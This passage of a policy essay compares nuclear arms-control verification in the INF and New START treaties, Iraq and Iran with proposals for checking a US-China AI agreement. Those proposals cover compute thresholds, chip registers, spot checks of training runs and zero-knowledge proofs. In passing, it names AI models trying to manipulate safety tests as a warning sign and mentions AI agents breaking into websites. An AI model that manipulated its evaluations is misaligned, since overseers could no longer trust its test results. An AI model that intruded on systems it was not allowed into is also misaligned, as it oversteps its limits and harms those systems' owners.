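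The periods without inspectors are more informative, because they show what each side believed when it could not check. Between START I and New START, from December 2009 to February 2011, neither side had the right to inspect the other's long-range forces. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to continue in the spirit of the old treaty, and Washington did not accuse Russia of using the gap to cheat. In March 2022, two years after the pandemic pause began and a week into the invasion of Ukraine, both countries were still in compliance and exchanging notifications, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. By January 2023 the State Department was complaining that it could not verify Russia's warhead numbers precisely, though it still thought Russia had probably been below the limit at the end of 2022 (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Two years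 later, when it no longer had Russia's data either, it could not certify compliance.

American confidence therefore depended less on whether inspectors were present than on whether the data kept coming and whether relations were tolerable. The effects of the data and of the relations are hard to separate, because the war in Ukraine ended both within a year. Fourteen months without visits around 2010 did little harm when the two presidents were on good terms and were negotiating a new treaty. Perhaps there was some trust in those years, and the inspections may have contributed to it, but any such trust did not survive the invasion.

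The confidence that remained after 2022 was closer to reliance than to trust. American officials were still confident that Russia had not built up its forces on a large scale, which they could check by satellite. They lost confidence about small numbers of warheads, which satellites cannot count and which inspections and declarations had helped to check. If inspections had taught them that Russia would keep its word unwatched, their doubts should not have matched so closely what they could no longer see.

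Some cooperation outlasted the inspections. The two countries kept notifying each other of missile launches under their 1988 agreement, and in February 2026 their militaries agreed to restore the high-level contacts they had broken off in 2021. Both sides had reason to do this even without goodwill, because neither wants the other to mistake a test launch for an attack. Putin's offer of September 2025 would have required more trust, since he asked Washington to keep to the limits for a year and take his word that Russia would do the same, with no return of inspectors or data exchanges.

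## Inspections in Iraq and Iran

The United States and Russia inspected each other's bases on equal terms, and if one refused an inspection, the other could refuse in return. Iraq after 1991 and Iran after 2015 admitted inspectors but sent none of their own. The governments that had demanded these inspections said openly that they did not trust the hosts, so both cases test how far verification can work without trust.

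### Declaring, hiding and destroying in Iraq

In 1991 a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections, 1991-1998*, Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the machinery for making them, and ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. Trade sanctions would continue until it did. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material around the world, handled the nuclear programme. Iraq had to declare everything, and the inspectors would check its declarations and supervise the destruction.

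Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept back 85, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), and it did not declare its biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted that it had kept weapons back, but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. The claim later proved largely true, but Iraq's only evidence was buried scrap metal, and it said it had no documents like the signed report Soviet officers got when they blew up an SS-20 missile in front of Americans.

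The inspectors nevertheless achieved a great deal. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999), by a panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim, found that they had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported, and had supervised or certified the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and 600 tonnes of chemical agent. The Federation of American Scientists counts about 38,000 munitions up to 1997, probably because it includes only those that Iraq destroyed under supervision. UNSCOM also had Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, demolished, and by February 1994 the IAEA had removed all the nuclear material that Iraq could have used in a weapon.

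Most of this destruction involved weapons that Iraq had declared, and nearly all of it happened before 1994. The biological programme came to light only in 1995. That August, Hussein Kamal, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large cache of documents. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) admits that Iraq had "very substantially misled" the inspectors for four years. The inspectors had to withdraw favourable findings because they had generally accepted Iraq's declarations at face value.

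After that the inspectors wanted physical or written proof of everything. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that Iraq controlled the information, so Iraq had to provide the proof. The inspectors had good reason to insist on this, but it was hard even for a government with no banned weapons left. The Amorim panel accepted that no search of a whole country can prove the absence of things that are easy to hide. It said that how much uncertainty to accept was "a policy judgement".

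### Spying through the inspectors

According to Time, the inspectors in Iraq turned from monitoring to spying because Saddam would not cooperate, and the United States was glad to help. They began to intercept the communications of people they suspected of hiding weapons. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, said the UN ran the operation. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, agreed that the UN ran it until March 1998, but said in an interview reproduced by the Global Policy Forum that the United States then took it over with the approval of Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler. By July the Americans could listen from a distance.

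Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post in January that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had evidence he considered convincing that inspectors had helped collect intelligence Washington used in its efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. In March Gellman described another operation, in which American agencies had for three years placed agents and equipment in UN teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army without telling UNSCOM. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged the intelligence gathering but said that all of it was meant to help UNSCOM find weapons. He would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

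Most of the sources for the spying stories were anonymous officials, and Ritter had resigned in August 1998 after quarrelling with Washington, so some details are uncertain. An article reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1999) claims that Washington wanted the information for future air strikes and that the revelations ended UNSCOM. The second claim does not fit the dates, because Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998 and Butler withdrew his inspectors on 16 December, ahead of American and British bombing and three weeks before the stories appeared. FAIR, a group that monitors the press, has complained that newspapers later wrote as if Iraq had expelled the inspectors.

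The revelations mainly made it harder for inspectors to return. Iraq had long called them spies, which had sounded like an excuse but now proved partly right. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors for nearly three years. The Amorim panel had recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to the inspectors, but such a rule reassures the host country only if it believes the inspectors will follow it.

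### Sixteen weeks of searching

Iraq accepted inspectors again in September 2002 under threat of an American invasion, and they started work on 27 November. UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites before it left on 18 March 2003, and the IAEA made 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). Between them they visited 115 places that no inspector had seen before. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews but got 14.

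Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA until 1997, headed UNMOVIC. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) told the Security Council on 27 January that Iraq was cooperating fairly well on access, but not on substance. Its declaration of some 12,000 pages was mostly a reprint of earlier documents. He compared Iraq unfavourably with South Africa, which had decided for itself to give up nuclear weapons and had welcomed inspectors as a way of convincing others. Blix said inspection was meant to lead to trust and was "not built upon the premise of trust", though it needed some mutual confidence from the beginning.

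The inspectors did find some banned items. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile had flown 183 kilometres in a test, 33 over the limit, and Iraq destroyed 72 of them under supervision. (Blix's figure of 50 seems to cover only missiles already with the army.) The inspectors also found a few empty chemical warheads. At one site they watched Iraqis dig up the remains of bombs that Iraq said it had filled with biological agents and destroyed in 1991. Together with earlier excavations, this accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs, and the liquid in two of them tested positive for anthrax. The excavations confirmed Iraq's account of many of the bombs but could not show how much anthrax it had made.

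Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council in January that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He asked for a few more months as "a valuable investment in peace" (MERIP, *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War*, 2003). On 7 March he added that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. At the same meeting, some members asked for more time for inspections, while others insisted that Iraq had not decided to disarm (United Nations, 2003). The Congressional Research Service (2003) concluded that the findings had not convinced a majority that force was necessary. The United States and Britain invaded on 19 March.

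In June, Blix (2003) reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that UNMOVIC had found no evidence of resumed weapons programmes and, apart from the missiles, no significant quantities of banned items. The list of things Iraq could not account for was as long as before, but he warned the Council against concluding "that something exists just because it is unaccounted for".

The occupying powers then searched the country. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, could go anywhere and question anyone. Its first head, David Kay, told the Senate in January 2004 that almost everyone, himself included, had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. His successor, Charles Duelfer, had been UNSCOM's deputy head and had sat on the Amorim panel. Duelfer's final report that autumn found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had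 not rebuilt its nuclear programme, though Saddam hoped to resume work once sanctions ended. American troops later found several thousand old chemical shells and warheads from before 1991, so the earlier inspectors had not found everything, but they had been right that no active programme was visible.

After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had kept inspectors out partly because he feared Iran would discover how weak Iraq was. If that is true, he was hiding that he had no banned weapons, and he faced the same trade-off between transparency and security as Khrushchev had.

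### Whom the Council had to trust

Under the INF Treaty, each government relied on its own officers to count the other's missiles. In Iraq, the members of the Security Council depended on an international staff and on each other's intelligence about where to look. Verification therefore reduced their need to trust Saddam but required them to trust the inspectors.

How much an official should learn from inspections that find nothing depends on how likely he thinks the inspectors were to find hidden stocks. Suppose that in November 2002 two officials each think there is a 90% chance that Iraq has such stocks. One believes that UNMOVIC would find them nine times in ten, and the other believes it would find them one time in ten. After sixteen weeks without a find, the first lowers his estimate to 47% and the second only to 89%, though both have read the same reports.

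The second official had some reason for his opinion. Before 1991 the IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a large secret programme, and UNSCOM had been wrong until 1995. He could also have credited the inspectors with learning from those failures and with exposing the Niger forgeries that Western intelligence services had passed on. In hindsight, the inspectors deserved more trust than the agencies that doubted them.

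One can fairly object that trust in inspectors is easier to justify than trust in a hostile government, since Blix had no weapons to hide and other experts could check his methods. But he neither asserted that Iraq still had weapons nor ruled it out, so his reports could not settle what the Council should do. The United States took the gaps in Iraq's accounts as proof of concealment, while France and Russia took the lack of finds as a reason to continue inspections. Inspections gave the Council better evidence, but its members still had to trust one another to judge it in good faith.

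### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iraq's secret programme also changed nuclear inspection elsewhere. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), this near miss led governments to greatly strengthen a system that had concentrated on declared sites. Under the stronger rules, which states accept in an agreement called an Additional Protocol, inspectors can also look for undeclared sites. Iran agreed to apply such a protocol in July 2015, as part of a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

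| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20%, until January 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Estimated time to a bomb's worth | 2 to 3 months | At least a year | About 10 years |

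Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% in a typical weapon. The IAEA counts about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. Producing that much from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work, and Iran's basic centrifuge did a little under one unit a year. At that rate, 5,060 centrifuges would have taken slightly more than a year. All 19,000 would have taken three or four months, or less if they had started with Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium.

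The Iran deal let inspectors monitor the whole supply chain as well as the enrichment plants, including centrifuge workshops for 20 years and the output of uranium mills for 25. To build a bomb in secret, Iran would have needed hidden sources of uranium and centrifuges as well as a hidden plant. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could not reach a missile at an undeclared base, and the Iran deal narrowed that gap considerably.

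If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site and Iran refused access, they had 14 days to agree. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties (the seven governments and the European Union) had seven days to decide by at least five votes, and Iran had three days to comply. The United States, the three European governments and the EU could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China together.

Critics said that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. They were probably too pessimistic about work with uranium. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, and the inspectors still found traces of enriched uranium. Computer work or tests with ordinary explosives might leave much less evidence. The parties never used the procedure before the United States withdrew, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

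President Obama presented the deal as built on verification instead of trust, and John Kerry, who had negotiated it, said that nothing in it depended on trust. Wheeler and colleagues cite these claims as a recent example of the argument that verification can substitute for trust. The description was reasonable for the American side. Washington did rely on the IAEA, its own intelligence and its partners' votes, but if Iran cheated, it could withdraw sanctions relief and restore UN sanctions through a procedure that no other government could veto.

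Before it got any relief under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, dismantled about two thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor at Arak with concrete. In return, President Obama suspended American sanctions by signing waivers, which he or his successor had to renew every few months. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel such a deal with the stroke of a pen. Even if Obama intended to keep the deal, he could not guarantee that his successor would. Gorbachev had similar doubts about what a weakened Reagan could deliver.

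### Compliance without assurance

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, and sanctions relief began. The agency's quarterly reports then found that Iran was within the main limits. Twice in 2016 Iran held slightly more than the agreed 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, and shipped the excess abroad. The Trump administration itself told Congress twice in 2017 that Iran was complying.

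President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and support for armed groups. He also pointed to documents on past weapons work that Israel had taken from a Tehran warehouse and revealed a week earlier. The documents gave some reason for distrust, since they later led inspectors to an undeclared site with traces of uranium. But they mostly described work from before 2004, and no inspector had reported that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits on enrichment.

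Inspections in Iran could not guarantee that Washington would keep providing sanctions relief. Suppose the uranium and centrifuges Iran gave up were worth 5, and relief was worth 2 for each year it lasted. If there was a 20% chance each year that Washington would leave the deal before providing that year's relief, Iran could expect relief worth 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + …), or 8, and should sign. At 30%, it could expect only 4.7 and should refuse. Better inspections in Iran would raise the expected relief only if they made Washington likelier to stay.

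Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China read the same inspection reports as the United States and stayed in the Iran nuclear deal after it withdrew. Their companies mostly left Iran, though, for fear of American penalties. Inspections can therefore remove one reason for leaving a deal, the suspicion that the other side is cheating, but not the others. The United States left openly, so inspectors had nothing to detect. A treaty approved by the Senate would have been somewhat harder to abandon, but the United States has also withdrawn from the ABM and INF treaties, which the Senate had approved.

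Iran kept to the limits for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded both the 300-kilogram and 3.67% limits. It then began using more advanced centrifuges, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60%. Iran announced most of these steps because it needed the other parties to know about them in order to bargain for relief, and inspectors confirmed them. But in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The agency could still weigh uranium at the declared plants, but it was losing track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

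By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to the IAEA estimate in Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). If Iran enriched it further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure. Each bomb would need only about a hundred more units of enrichment work, a fiftieth of what it would take starting from natural uranium.

### Bombed sites and missing uranium

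On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to the agency, and the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined the bombing on the 22nd, and Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that another war, which began on 28 February 2026, again damaged nuclear sites.

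Iran has not let inspectors into its bombed nuclear plants since June 2025. In the three months before the November 2026 meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The agency no longer knows where Iran's enriched uranium is. It also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, though diplomats suspect it is in tunnels under the city (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*). The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, according to Weiss.

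At the November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). He was right that the attacks had ended the inspections at these plants, but Iran had already been cutting back the agency's access for four years.

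Libnanews notes that the agency's failure to verify the uranium stock does not show that Iran has diverted it to weapons. Blix had said much the same about Iraq's missing anthrax. The stakes are higher in Iran because inspectors had measured the uranium shortly before they lost sight of it, whereas nobody knew whether Iraq's missing weapons still existed.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has proposed that Iran restore access in "incremental steps". Iran would have to report the condition of its plants and the location of its uranium, and let inspectors check. The agency would report the answers to its board, which includes the United States, the country that bombed three of Iran's declared sites. The agency's November report was confidential, but Reuters had a copy by the day it was issued.

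## Verifying an agreement on AI between rival states

No international body has ever counted the chips used to train AI models, whereas inspectors had weighed Iran's uranium before they lost track of it. The United States and China, which build the most capable models, have so far mostly agreed to continue talks.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May, Chinese officials said the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI. Little had come of it by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led the first round later that month, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported. During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to meet again in November and to open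 a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it meant a stolen model, a computer intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the hotline. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the possibility that AI agents could accidentally break into sensitive American or Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents had broken into several websites. He thought it unclear how one government would then assure the other that it was not attacking. A government can give that assurance over a hotline, but the hotline gives the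 recipient no way to check it, so it helps most when the recipient is already inclined to believe the caller.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 was also a confidence-building measure, but it gave states a right to inspect.

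The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Monitoring would be very hard, because the promise concerns what happens inside a command centre in wartime, and a software change could remove the human overnight. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*,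 2026). The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November.

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Even if he meant it, he has two years left in office, and three days earlier his Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips. Gorbachev was similarly unsure what Reagan could deliver, and inspectors cannot remove that uncertainty.

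### No trust and no way to verify?

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI "czar" until May and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, doesn't think a serious agreement is achievable. He said in September that China's compliance with any AI commitment would be impossible to check, unlike the Soviet Union's compliance with its nuclear commitments. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that if American companies paused, the Chinese would race ahead.

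Sacks makes the Cold War sound easier than it was. In the early 1980s Washington did not trust Moscow either, and in 1987 American agencies still disagreed widely about how many SS-20 missiles there were. Negotiators had to create the means of checking. Sacks is right that nobody can verify an AI agreement today, but that does not settle whether anyone could after a few years of preparation.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) starts from the same lack of trust but reaches the opposite conclusion. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs that AI is becoming dangerous, and on which development work must slow or stop when the signs appear. She grants that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that verification can take the place of trust if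 cheating is so easy to detect, and its consequences so serious, that neither government would gain from it.

Wagman's proposal depends on whether a rival can observe the warning signs. One of them, an unusual rise in computing power use, leaves physical traces. The others include AI systems doing more of the research on their successors, models trying to manipulate safety tests, and companies no longer knowing what their systems are doing. The evidence for these is in a company's own records. Wagman says that placing independent evaluators inside companies, an idea American developers have taken up, would not solve the problem between rival states.

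### Declaring every large training run

A rule about computing power is therefore the natural test of the two views. Another War on the Rocks article sets out a demanding version. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a certain amount of compute, and would ban undeclared runs above that level. AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare the records with inventories of chips, and could ask for access if it found a discrepancy.

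The rule would make surprise harder without limiting how powerful a model either country could build. It is much weaker than the agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would halt dangerous AI development and track chips to enforce limits on training.

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, so the usual measure of a run is the number of these operations. The number of chips a run needs is

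chips = C / (r × t)

where C is the number of operations in the run, r is the number of useful operations a chip performs each second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁷ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but in a large run it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips. At 40% of its peak, r is 4 × 10¹⁴. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs about 290,000 chips. Each draws 0.7 kilowatts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling brings this to about 1.4. The whole run therefore needs about 405 megawatts, as much as a third of a million American homes use on average.

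The H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, has more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so the same numbers apply. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they also reach 40% of that and need about 2 kilowatts each, the run takes 116,000 chips and 230 megawatts.

| Size of run | Chip | Length | Chips needed | Power |
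| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁷ | H100 or H200 | 100 days | 290,000 | 405 MW |
| 10²⁷ | H100 or H200 | 400 days | 72,000 | 100 MW |
| 10²⁷ | Blackwell | 100 days | 116,000 | 230 MW |
| 10²⁶ | H100 or H200 | 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁴ | H100 or H200 | 100 days | 290 | 0.4 MW |

The same rule would expose the two countries unequally, since an American company using Blackwell chips could do the run with 40% as many chips as a Chinese company would need using H200s. The choice of threshold matters even more, because a run of 10²⁷ operations needs an industrial site, while one of 10²⁴ would fit in an ordinary office building.

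The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an operation. A chip does roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and developers increasingly train with a mixture of number formats. Two governments that counted differently could reach totals for the same training run that differed by a factor of two, and so disagree about whether it crossed the threshold. The dispute over the 9M729 missile lasted years partly because Moscow and Washington had never agreed on a way to measure its range.

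### Satellites and chip records

A rival can look for large sites without the host's help. A data centre that draws 400 megawatts needs large buildings, substations and cooling equipment that appear in satellite photographs, and infrared images show whether the equipment is giving off heat. Such a site would be harder to hide than an SS-20 missile. A developer could divide a training run among ten sites of 40 megawatts each, but the chips in a run constantly exchange results, so the sites would need very fast links and the run would probably lose efficiency.

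Satellites can't show what a data centre is doing. Chips give off similar heat whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, and a company may switch between the two in an afternoon. During the Cold War, American analysts could at least assume that a shed built for Soviet SS-20 missiles contained them.

The next check would be a register of chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so in principle the two governments could record each chip at the factory and track it from owner to owner. The register would have to be nearly complete. If a country had three million chips of the H100's speed and its register missed 3% of them, the missing 90,000 could finish an undeclared run of 10²⁷ operations in about 320 days. In a fast-moving field that may be too slow to be worthwhile, though not by a large margin.

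The same percentage of error would also matter more for American chips than for Chinese ones. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If a register missed 2% of the chips in each country, the missing American chips would have about a third as much computing power as all of China's chips. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for a more accurate count of American chips than of their own.

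A register by country would also miss chips that move between countries or that someone rents from abroad. The American restrictions of November were partly meant to stop Chinese organisations from renting computing power in overseas data centres, so American officials evidently think this happens on some scale. Bessent says China is ordering few H200s while it tries to build its own supply. Only China would know how many chips its factories made. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar difficulty by posting inspectors at the factory gate, and a chip register might need them too.

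### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Activity inside the buildings is harder to check, and the host has to help. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how the two countries might do this. Twelve Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together, which is unusual in this field. They first turn general aims into checkable claims, such as "this run used less than the declared amount of compute". They then distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

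Oversight most naturally means oversight by people, such as inspectors who visit a site, interview staff and read records. Random sampling would make such visits effective at detecting a large run. Suppose a country declares two million chips as fast as the H100. Over a year they provide 730 million chip-days, of which an undeclared run of 10²⁷ operations would use 29 million, or 4%. If inspectors could pick a chip and a day at random and reliably find out what the chip had been doing, 20 picks would have a 56% chance of hitting the run and 75 picks a 95% chance. New START's ten checks a year were much less likely to find a handful of overloaded missiles.

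Reliable verification would be difficult because inspectors would be reading logs kept by the host's own engineers. They would also see only declared chips, so they would miss a run on hidden chips no matter how many declared ones they checked. INF inspectors were similarly limited to declared sites.

Infrastructure-based verification presumably means building the checks into the hardware and the data centre. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), a blog post from Amodo, lists several such devices. Network taps measure how much data passes between groups of chips. Training a very large model needs heavy traffic among thousands of chips, while answering customers' questions mostly needs it within small groups, so a cap on traffic between groups would slow a secret training run without slowing service to customers. Power monitors show when a cluster is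 working hard. A proof of secure erasure shows that none of the earlier data remains in a chip's memory. The inspector sends enough random data to fill the memory and then asks for all of it back, which the chip can return only if it has overwritten everything else.

Whoever controls the building can tamper with such instruments, for example by feeding a power meter a false signal. The Stockholm negotiators faced the same problem with the inspectors' aircraft and agreed to choose the aircraft together. For AI, the two sides might have to design and build the devices together, which may be why Shih and colleagues discuss joint research that both sides could trust.

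Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its data. This works for small computations, but proof-based verification usually takes far more computing than the computation being proved, so nobody could yet prove a whole run of 10²⁷ operations.

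Spot checks would take less computing. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives the secretariat a short fingerprint of each copy, from which nobody can reconstruct the model. The inspectors then choose a few intervals at random. For each one, a computer in a sealed facility starts from the saved copy, repeats the declared training steps, and checks that the result matches the next fingerprint. If the developer saved 1,000 copies and the inspectors chose ten intervals, the repeat would take 1% of the computing used in the original run. To hide a lie about what the chips were doing, the developer would have to have faked the chosen intervals without knowing in advance which they would be.

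These checks are meant to account for the chips' time. If a company can show that its chips spent nearly every hour on declared work, they had too little time left for a secret run. The proofs cannot cover a chip that is missing from the register, so verification still depends on the satellites and the factory records.

### Answers without the underlying secrets

Such a sealed facility would be an information barrier, related to New START's neutron detector but more elaborate. The idea comes from efforts to verify that states are dismantling nuclear warheads. An inspector has to know that the object in a container is a real warhead, but the radiation that would show this also reveals secrets of its design. New START avoided the problem by counting covered objects. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a device that would measure the radiation from a container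 and then light a green or a red lamp. Green meant that the container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The governments never used the system.

The host feared that such a device might secretly record the measurements, and the inspector feared that it might light the green lamp for any object. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose some at random to take apart, while the host keeps the ones that have been near a warhead.

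In 2014 two physicists, Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston, and a computer scientist, Boaz Barak, proposed a method in which nobody ever records the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a technique from cryptography that convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. The inspector wants to know whether an object is identical to a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a row of detectors. The host knows that detector *i* would count cᵢ neutrons behind a genuine warhead, and secretly loads it beforehand with N − cᵢ counts. If the object lets through cᵢ′ neutrons, the detector then reads

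N − cᵢ + cᵢ′

For a genuine warhead, the number is N in every detector. The inspector sees equal numbers, apart from random scatter, and learns nothing about the shape inside. For a fake, some of the numbers differ.

A host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use with the reference warhead and which with the object being inspected. A set loaded to match the fake will be used with the reference warhead half the time, and the mismatch will reveal the cheating. A cheating host has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds. A Princeton team tested a version of the method on arrangements of metal cubes in 2016, but no government has used it in a treaty.

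The method assumes that the inspector can be sure the reference warhead is genuine, for instance because it came off a missile he chose himself. It also answers only one question about one object. Verifying an AI agreement would mean asking questions continually, which changes the problem, according to War on the Rocks. A single yes-or-no answer reveals almost nothing, but a hundred data centres each giving one answer a day would produce 36,500 answers a year, and these might show how often a laboratory ran experiments or how often its chips broke down. A rival could combine them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, and store them until it had better systems for analysing them.

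The War on the Rocks article therefore argues that any monitoring should meet a test it calls filterability, meaning that the inspected side can check for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore whatever else they see. The article calls it conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a determined state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and others, is more optimistic, arguing that many possible AI agreements could be verified without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. The two assessments differ less than they seem to, because building a check that works is easier than convincing a rival's intelligence service that the check leaks nothing.

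### Baker's argument from the nuclear record

In 2023 Baker examined how verification had worked in three types of nuclear agreement and found no known major failures under the strongest regimes. He argued that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed.

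The treaty record supports the first part. No banned missile is known to have passed the INF inspectors at a declared site, and the treaty did not cover the SS-23s that Moscow had supplied to its allies. Russia is suspected of slightly exceeding its warhead limit in 2024, after New START inspections had stopped. Iran openly broke the limits in its 2015 nuclear deal, and inspectors measured by how much. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, but it was working under an older and weaker inspection system.

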